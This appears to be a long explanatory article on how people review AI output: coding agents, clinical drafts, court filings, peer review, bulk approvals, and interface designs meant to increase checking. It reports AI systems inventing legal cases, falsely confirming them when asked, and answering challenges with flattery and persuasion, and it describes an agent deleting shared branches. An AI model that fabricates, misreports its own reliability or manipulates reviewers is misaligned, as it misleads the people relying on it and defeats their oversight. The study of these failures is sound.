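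When a developer finds a problem and asks the agent to fix it, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer feels obliged to reread everything. If an agent writes 400 lines and needs three rounds of corrections, a developer who rereads the whole file each time reads 1,600 lines in total. A diff between rounds reduces the rereading by showing which lines changed, but it doesn't show whether the unchanged lines still work with them.

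Developers cope by checking something easier than the code itself. Many of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although tests can miss errors and the agent had sometimes written them. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Interviewees were most trusting when the work was unfamiliar to them. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". They may have had little chance of noticing an error. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

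Experienced developers who approve actions quickly may still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users in the same study also interrupted the agent more often. In their own survey, 57% said they watch the output and intervene when needed.

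Watching an agent work is better suited to catching a misunderstood task than a dangerous command. A developer can notice over several minutes that an agent is building the wrong thing, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reads it. Developers' reasons for stepping in are consistent with this. 65% had done so because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, perhaps because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly.

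### Why plans get more scrutiny than commands

Developers seem to treat plans quite differently from commands. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, usually once, before the work begins, so someone who wants a particular feature can see if the agent has chosen the wrong approach. They also have more reason to read a plan, because a bad one wastes hours of their own time, while most unread commands turn out to be harmless.

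Some of the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't reflect differences in scrutiny, since developers also reject sound plans that they don't want. Several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees described planning as a negotiation in which they questioned the agent and refined its proposals over multiple rounds, so rejecting a plan is often part of the negotiation. Developers have much less to negotiate when the agent asks to run the tests.

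The amount of information reviewers see probably still matters. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely than others to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. These developers may be more careful people, although careful code review in general showed no such link. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. People also refused Yan's plain-language prompts fairly often, which is consistent with information making a difference. But plans and command prompts differ in both how often they appear and how much they show, and no study here varied one while holding the other fixed.

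Reviewing plans more closely doesn't make up for paying little attention to commands, because a plan leaves out most of what the agent will do. Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed trusted the plan to describe the work accurately and saw little need to follow what came after it. One said of the steps in between, "I don't care what it does". In the case of the old branches, a careful developer could have approved a plan to "delete branches that are no longer in use". Only the command would have shown that the agent was about to delete the copies on the shared server.

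## Doctors, lawyers and officials who sign off AI work

Anthropic's testers had no files of their own at risk, and many paid raters lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. By contrast, doctors who sign clinical notes and lawyers who file briefs have trained for years, and their professions hold them personally responsible for what they sign. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) recounts that in 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, declared the doctor "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. If training and responsibility were enough to make people check, these professionals should do it reliably.

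### Doctors editing AI-drafted messages

Many US health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages to their doctors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors fix problems in these drafts before sending them. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics each handled 18 patient messages with an AI draft attached. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

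On average, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor fixed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts went out with no edits. In most of the other misses, the doctor edited the draft but left the error in, so an edit doesn't prove that anyone checked the facts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

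Doctors might catch more errors with real patients, because they would know the person's history. They might also catch fewer, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and faulty drafts may be rarer in practice than in the simulation, where they made up 22% of the total.

A study published in September 2026 found an even lower catch rate. Junior clinicians working through simulated cases detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. According to Ashoo, they did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Under the cost-benefit rule, they should look harder as the possible harm grows, but people can only do that if they suspect an error.

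Omissions are a particular problem because nothing on the page looks wrong. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) give the example of a note that leaves out a patient's breathlessness, so the next clinician never learns that the patient mentioned it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught omissions about as often as other errors, finding a quarter to a third of each. It also cites a review study in which clinicians found only 50.4% of omissions, even with the source document alongside.

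### Doctors given a wrong diagnosis

In a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who had studied AI's weaknesses would resist its bad advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

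NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice. Doctors given the original recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors given the altered ones. Average scores on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had wrong advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors shown errors were right on about 62% of the cases with wrong advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), and their error rate on those cases was about four times that of the other group.

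The comparison group's good advice probably raised its score, so the gap likely reflects that benefit as well as the harm done by wrong advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't separate the two effects. Every participant had AI literacy training, so the trial also can't show whether the training helped, although Ashoo concludes from it that the training made no difference. The trial does show that doctors with 20 hours of training were still far from immune to wrong advice.

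Years of practice seem to help more, though not enough. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

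| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost identically when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which of its radiologists could catch a mistake. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms.

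### How long clinicians spend on AI-written notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. The largest set of timings comes from *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, 2026), which analysed records from 1,295 clinicians at a Swedish health care provider. The median editing time was 93 seconds. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the scribe, although the statistical analyst does not.

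The 93 seconds run from a clinician's first edit to the last, so they leave out any reading before the first edit and include any breaks. The figure also excludes 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, which make up 37% of the total, although the paper puts the share at about 42%. Clinicians may have accepted some of these notes unread, thrown some away, or edited some later in the medical record system, but Sanmark had no data to tell which.

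Clinicians' median editing time was 84.0 seconds in their first two months with the AI scribe and 84.5 seconds afterwards, and the share of notes they left unedited hardly changed. This is mild evidence against growing complacency, at least the kind that would show up in editing.

In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care. The comparison with 93 seconds is loose because the systems and notes differed, but clinicians in a simulation also have no patients waiting. In Sweden, surveyed clinicians estimated that the scribe cut their documentation time by about two minutes per note, a reduction that two more minutes of checking would cancel.

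Emergency doctors don't seem to check AI drafts more closely than their own notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared notes by the same clinicians across 14 US emergency departments. The clinicians spent about as long editing an AI draft as revising a note they had written themselves. Clinicians already know what is in their own notes, so an AI draft probably needs more checking than it gets.

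Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. In 31.3% of the notes, a strict review by AI models confirmed at least one error that a human reviewer would have to find. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. In one of those calls, the clinician had said that they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't.

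Two clinicians who checked samples of the findings agreed with 32 out of 33. But depending on the reviewers' standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The harsher of the two main AI reviewers confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors in a sample under a strict instruction and 79.0% of the same errors under a lenient one.

These errors were in drafts, and there is very little evidence on how many remain after a clinician signs, which is what matters for patients. Human review works only if clinicians do it and are good at it, and *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) concludes that the published evidence shows neither. If clinicians caught a third of the errors, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, about one signed note in five would still contain one (0.313 × 0.666 = 0.21). Clinicians who were present at the consultation might well do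 better.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot closer to real practice, in which 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 AI drafts of their own notes. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts, but judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. In a separate set of 960 notes, doctors left 14.9% unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. Like an approval rate, these editing figures don't show how careful the doctors were, because the pilot didn't test whether they had corrected the harmful errors. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, and the drafts seem unlikely to have differed that much in quality.

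The closest thing to a count of the errors reviewers miss comes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system where residents (doctors in training) edited AI-generated summaries of hospital stays. The residents changed a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the others, and senior doctors who then read the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the ones that began as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*.

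Review can work very well under other conditions. *For the record* cites a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues of notes dictated to speech-recognition software, in which human review cut the share containing a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Professional transcriptionists corrected the text before the doctor signed it. That was their whole job, whereas a doctor signing a scribe's note has to fit the checking between patients.

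### Invented cases in court

The most notorious AI error in law, citing a case that doesn't exist, is also one of the easiest to check. US lawyers cite a case by the volume and page where it was published. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. Anyone can type this into a legal database, some of which are free, and see in about a minute whether the case exists and has the right name. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer.

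ChatGPT invented a case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, for a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for cases against that argument. He couldn't find the full text of *Varghese* but cited it anyway. The page given in the citation, 1339, is in the middle of an unrelated decision. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing in March 2023 without looking up any of its cases.

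Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases. The judge ordered copies, and Mata's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it had said yes. Asking an AI to confirm its own answer is generally a poor check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged an AI's mistakes and the AI responded with flattery and other persuasion.

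In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to each real judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He said matters would have looked quite different if they had told the truth when Avianca first raised the problem.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the other side and the judge caught the fake cases that the lawyers had missed. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial court also missed fake cases. A woman asked the court to reopen her divorce, arguing that she hadn't been properly notified of it. The judge refused, in an order that relied on two cases that didn't exist. Her former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as is common in US courts. When the woman appealed and pointed out the fake cases, the lawyer defended the order with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant.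 In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

Another judge almost made the same mistake in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025). The retired judge, who was overseeing part of a California insurance dispute, found a brief's authorities persuasive, but when he went to read them, he discovered that some didn't exist. He wrote that he had almost included them in an order. He ordered the two firms behind the brief, one of them the international firm K&L Gates, to pay about $31,100.

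### What the count of court cases can and cannot show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions involving material invented by AI. The list contained 116 cases in late May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and an estimated 712 at the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, 2026).

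Penalties vary widely. In *Small Moves Canada v. Garner*, a tribunal found that a cited statute did not exist and declined to consider it, according to Charlotin's entry. In a British immigration case, a lawyer who cited one invented authority and misrepresented four real ones faced referral to a professional regulator, Charlotin records. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not effective deterrents, given how many earlier cases there were to cite.

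The rising total doesn't prove her right. Far more lawyers were using AI in 2026 than in 2023, so the number of cases could rise steeply even if each lawyer had become more careful. Testing her claim would require knowing how many filings were prepared with AI, and nobody does. The 2,184 cases would be about one in 46 if there had been 100,000 such filings, or about one in 4,600 if there had been 10 million.

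The count also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reproduces Charlotin's warning that the list doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court. The list includes people who represented themselves, who have neither the training nor the professional duties of a lawyer, so it doesn't count only lawyers' failures.

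The list is also an unreliable guide to who is careless. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 cases and found that they overwhelmingly involved lawyers at small firms or working alone. These lawyers may have less help with checking and poorer access to legal databases. But large firms may also correct more errors before a judge sees them, and *Lacey* shows that large firms can miss errors too.

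Fake cases are probably the easiest errors to catch, because a reviewer can search for the citation in a database. Specialist legal research tools, which look up real documents before answering, still gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions in a study cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Such an answer may cite a real case that doesn't support the point, and a reviewer has to read the case to find that out.

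### Invented references in peer review

AI errors can also get through the checks on scientific papers. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Both the authors, who are responsible for their references, and the expert reviewers had let these through.

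GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection tools, reported a lower figure in January 2026. It scanned 4,841 NeurIPS papers and found about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of them, or about 1% of the papers. The conferences and methods differ, and a reference with a mangled title can look either invented or sloppy. NeurIPS replied, fairly, that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. But an invented reference does show that nobody looked it up, and a reviewer who skipped that check may have skipped harder ones.

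Looking up a reference takes about a minute, but a paper may have 60, so a reviewer with five papers would need five hours for references alone. Reviewers are usually unpaid and see their job as judging the research, but Naito reports that an estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, were written entirely by AI.

Naito puts the problem as a simple inequality. Reviewers can do a proper job only if

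V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L is the time that a proper review of each one takes, and C is the time reviewers have. When V × L exceeds C for long, reviewers have to skip items or skimp on them, whatever their training. Patent offices provide some evidence for this from work without AI. When examiners get promoted, they have fewer hours for each application, and they then search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones.

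### Approving decisions in bulk

Cigna, a US health insurer, used a system called PXDX to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flag combinations that Cigna didn't cover. A company doctor then signed off the rejections. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they signed off batches of 50 claims in about ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

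Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system sorts claims by matching codes, uses no AI, and speeds up payment for routine tests and procedures. It also said the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, although the patient can still end up with the bill.

In total, the doctors spent about 100 hours on the 300,000 claims. A proper review, at five minutes per claim, would have taken 25,000 hours. The doctors' medical training made no difference to claims they never opened. Naito's argument is mainly about courts, patent offices and journals, which can't control how much people send them. But Cigna could decide how many claims to flag and how many doctors to employ, so the shortage of time was the company's own choice.

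In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian news outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation of Lavender, an AI system the Israeli military reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

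The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and its own rules. The officers' account comes from anonymous sources, and outsiders can't easily test it. If it is accurate, the check could catch a woman marked by mistake but would miss every civilian man marked by mistake.

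### Cost, volume and who bears the loss

| What people sign | What a proper check takes | Number of items | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | Comparing the draft with the medical record | 18 in the simulation | The patient |
| Clinical notes | Comparing the draft with a remembered conversation | Typically about 170 per doctor in a two-month pilot | The patient |
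| Court citations | About a minute to confirm that a case exists, longer to read it | 15 in the *Shahid* appeal brief | The client or opponent, and the lawyer if caught |
| References in papers | About a minute to confirm that a reference exists | Often dozens per paper | Readers |
| Cigna's rejections | Reading the claim and the patient's file | More than 300,000 in two months | The patient |
| Lavender's targets, as reported | Examining the intelligence on each person | Up to 37,000 | The person targeted and those nearby |

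Volume accounts for much of what happened at Cigna, where nobody could have reviewed that many claims in the time available. It can't explain *Mata v. Avianca*, where the lawyers had only a handful of cases to look up, at about a minute each, and were personally liable for mistakes. Schwartz, one of the lawyers, told the court that he hadn't realised ChatGPT could make up cases. He put the chance of an error close to zero, so he saw no need to check.

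Lawyers now have little excuse for not knowing the risk of AI-fabricated citations, but encountering one may prompt more checking than knowing the risk does. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 Indian law students, of whom 81.6% knew that citing invented cases could put them in contempt of court. Students who had repeatedly encountered fabricated citations scored 4.2 out of 5 for how often they verified citations, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. These scores are self-reported, and the checking habit could have come first, since students who check more will also find more fabrications.

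Being responsible for AI output probably makes reviewers check it somewhat more carefully when someone else is likely to look at it too. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes faced more scrutiny over billing and lawsuits reported putting more effort into correcting them. Axios cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers skipped validation mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A doctor is just as responsible for a note that no one will audit, but has less reason to expect consequences.

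Courts have an advantage over hospitals and insurers in catching mistakes, because a lawyer's opponent gains by finding them. Avianca's lawyers exposed the fake cases in *Mata*, and the former wife's side exposed those in *Shahid*. No one has a comparable interest in searching a patient's notes for errors, which may be one reason much less is known about the errors doctors leave in.

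## Which interface designs increase checking

Most reviewers don't have an opponent looking for the errors they miss, so designers have tried to get reviewers to check more themselves. Some designs prompt a check, for example by making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Some make checking easier by showing the relevant source text next to a claim. Others point reviewers to the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong.

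Researchers judge these designs by how often people open sources, how many wrong answers they accept, or how accurate their final decisions are. A design that improves one of these often leaves the others unchanged or makes them worse.

### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether similar steps, called cognitive forcing, would help people who use AI. Their 199 online participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how many carbohydrates each would save. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

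Some people saw the suggestion at once, in some cases with a confidence score. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The three forcing steps gave similar results, so the table combines them:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
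| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often with a forcing step as without one, though still much less often than people with no AI. But overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, so people probably also rejected more good advice.

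That trade-off gets worse as AI improves. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, then per 100 answers a forcing step would stop people from accepting about one wrong answer but lead them to reject nearly five right ones. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The experiment also didn't measure checking, so people who had to answer first may have examined the AI's suggestion more carefully, or they may simply have kept their own answer.

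Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps did especially little for people who don't much enjoy thinking hard (those low in "need for cognition"). Buçinca and colleagues also found somewhat larger benefits for people who do enjoy it, although both groups got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing steps can make automation bias worse.

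Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested steps that force reviewers to think during longer tasks, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of a productivity app, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and the rest just clicked "Proceed".

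People who had to identify an assumption accepted fewer flawed plans than those who answered the what-if question. But neither group differed reliably from the people who clicked "Proceed", so these comparisons don't show that either question is better than none. People rated the what-if question as more helpful, although those who answered it accepted flawed plans most often, so a company that chose between the two questions by asking its users would probably pick the worse one.

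Ghosh and colleagues also ran a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, but two of its results contradict the raw data. In the model, the assumptions question made people less accurate than no question, and people judged flawed plans more accurately than sound ones. Both results would make sense if the team had accidentally set the model to predict mistakes instead of correct judgments, in which case the assumptions question would have helped. As published, the study is weak evidence on whether the question improves or reduces accuracy.

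### Source passages and AI explanations

A reviewer can check a claim faster if the software finds the relevant text. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 people, who each judged 15 pieces of information that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made 30% of the pieces wrong. For example, an answer might give the location of a Scottish study as Alberta, Canada.

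One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked most relevant. A third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
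| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The last two rows are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the explanations clearly led people to miss more errors. People who read them accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, three times the share among people who read passages.

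This was a harsh test of explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway, but otherwise participants read a defence of the answer and thought it was an independent check. People might do better with an AI told to look for mistakes, or to give the case for and against each answer.

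Still, other experiments support the same conclusion. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The drawn routes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes helped because anyone could see a line going through a wall. A written justification for a false answer may contain no error that obvious, in which case the reader needs the source to find it.

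The best design also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If only 5% of the answers in Irons and colleagues' experiment had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, overall accuracy would have been about 84% with passages, 90% with the full article and 95% with explanations. People would also have been right 95% of the time if they had accepted every answer without reading it, yet a company that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the explanations.

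The experiment can't provide a checking rate, because the researchers excluded work on any article where the person had opened little or none of the supporting material. It shows how people perform once they look at that material, and in everyday use many don't look. Short passages may also work less well for complex answers. When the answer was a list or a summary, people were most accurate with the full article, although its advantage over passages could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may leave out important information from elsewhere in the article.

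### Links from each claim to its source

Citations in AI reports usually link to a whole web page, so the reader has to find the relevant sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested the citations of 14 language models. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, and for the leading models, more than 80% led to relevant pages. Yet the share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from 24% to 77%.

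*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) describes a more exact kind of link, called SymGen. The AI summarizes a data table and, in place of each number, inserts a reference to the cell that holds it. The software then fills in the number, and readers can hover over it to see which cell it came from.

Sixty people each judged whether four summaries of basketball games, two with these links and two without, matched the statistics. The researchers had created errors by replacing a reference with one to a slightly different number, so a figure might be off by one or two. With the links, people took 20% less time but were no better at finding errors. They also felt 5% more confident, which their accuracy didn't justify.

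At work, reviewers could use the time saved to check more summaries. The experiment doesn't show whether they would, because checking these four summaries was the participants' whole task and they earned a bonus for right answers. The links also cover only the numbers. If a summary says that a player "led the team" with 20 points, a reviewer can use the link to confirm the 20 but not that nobody scored more.

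Later systems extend this idea to ordinary text. *LAQuer* (2025) lets readers select any part of an AI answer and see its source text, so they don't have to search a long passage for one detail. *HoT* (2025) tested 63 students and found that they verified answers to maths and reading questions faster when highlights showed which facts from the question the AI had used. It also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

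Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether more detailed links to sources change what people do. They had 26 NASA researchers and engineers edit two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars exploration. The participants could ask a chatbot questions about the papers. In one version of the chatbot, clicking a highlight in an answer brought up the source text. The other version, PaperTrail, split each answer into claims, matched them to evidence and marked those with no support. It also listed claims from the papers that the answer had left out.

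Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than without it (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22). They also clicked on evidence more often, 12.5 times on average instead of 8.3, though this difference could be due to chance. But they left about as much of the AI's draft unchanged. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. This may be because participants had only about 20 minutes per draft and were using an unfamiliar tool, which they rated as less usable. The measure also counts changed words rather than corrected errors, so fixing one false number would barely affect the score. Even so, trusting an AI less doesn't guarantee that people will rewrite its output.

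*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for food scientists that shows the retrieved evidence before the AI's answer, so that people can form a view first. This combines a forcing step with easier access to sources. Some of the six researchers who tried it traced problems back to the evidence or to the AI's choice of search terms. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool helped them find more errors. Users couldn't tell that the answer had left out a fact when it was missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge, a limit that applies to any design of this kind.

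### Showing where the AI is unsure

An interface can also show users the AI system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of doing this with 192 US adults who didn't work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. They could open links in each answer or use a Google search panel beside it.

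The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four versions. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth group saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

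| | No display | Whole answer | Claims and arguments | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a link | 55.7% | no clear change | 31.8% | no clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no clear change | 24.7% | no clear change |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Accepted its wrong answers | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

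People who saw the diagram opened far fewer links. One of them said, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". Some people seem to have used the diagram instead of the sources, although the same AI had produced both the answer and the uncertainty scores. Shading single words didn't reduce checking, but it made people agree with the AI more often. None of the displays clearly changed accuracy or the time people took.

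People with the diagram checked less but accepted about as many wrong answers as people with no display. One reason may be that the extra checks didn't help much, since the questions were hard even for people who looked things up. One participant who said they carefully verified answers with web searches still got half of them wrong.

Another reason may be that the diagram mostly discouraged unnecessary searches. People who saw it searched the web for 33.9% of the wrong answers, about the same as the overall rate in the group with no display, but for only 15.7% of the right ones. The link-opening figures for this group are inconsistent, because the rates split by whether the AI was right, 11.8% and 20.4%, can't average to the overall 31.8%. The direction of the change in link opening is probably reliable, but its exact size isn't.

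Simpler labels also have small and sometimes unhelpful effects. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verify some but not all chatbot answers, usually by searching online or looking at the sources. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common methods, although 79% said that for health questions it was important to know when the AI wasn't confident.

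The team then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a medicine dose. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, sources combined with cautious or confident wording, or nothing extra. People rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. They rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62.

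A confident label changed people's opinion of an answer about as much as its correctness did. The wrong physics answer came from multiplying two numbers instead of dividing them, which gave an acceleration of 8 instead of 2, so some people could have caught the error without opening a source. Because the experiment used a screenshot, it can't show whether labels lead people to check more or less. An interview suggests they could do either. One person said confidence would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

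Highlighting the uncertain phrases in an answer carries the same risk. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for doing this, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the rest. The method finds uncertainty partly by looking for claims that change when the AI answers the same question several times. A false claim that the AI repeats every time therefore looks certain and stays unmarked.

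If a tool marks 60% of the errors and people check only the marked phrases, they can catch at most 60%. That would be a big improvement for someone who would otherwise check a tenth of the answer, but a loss for someone who would check all of it. People can also overreact to highlights. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text made people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

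Highlights can still save time if they are as accurate as the model's verdicts on Brunello and colleagues' logic datasets, but a company would first have to test their accuracy on its own data.

### Annoyance, habit and short trials

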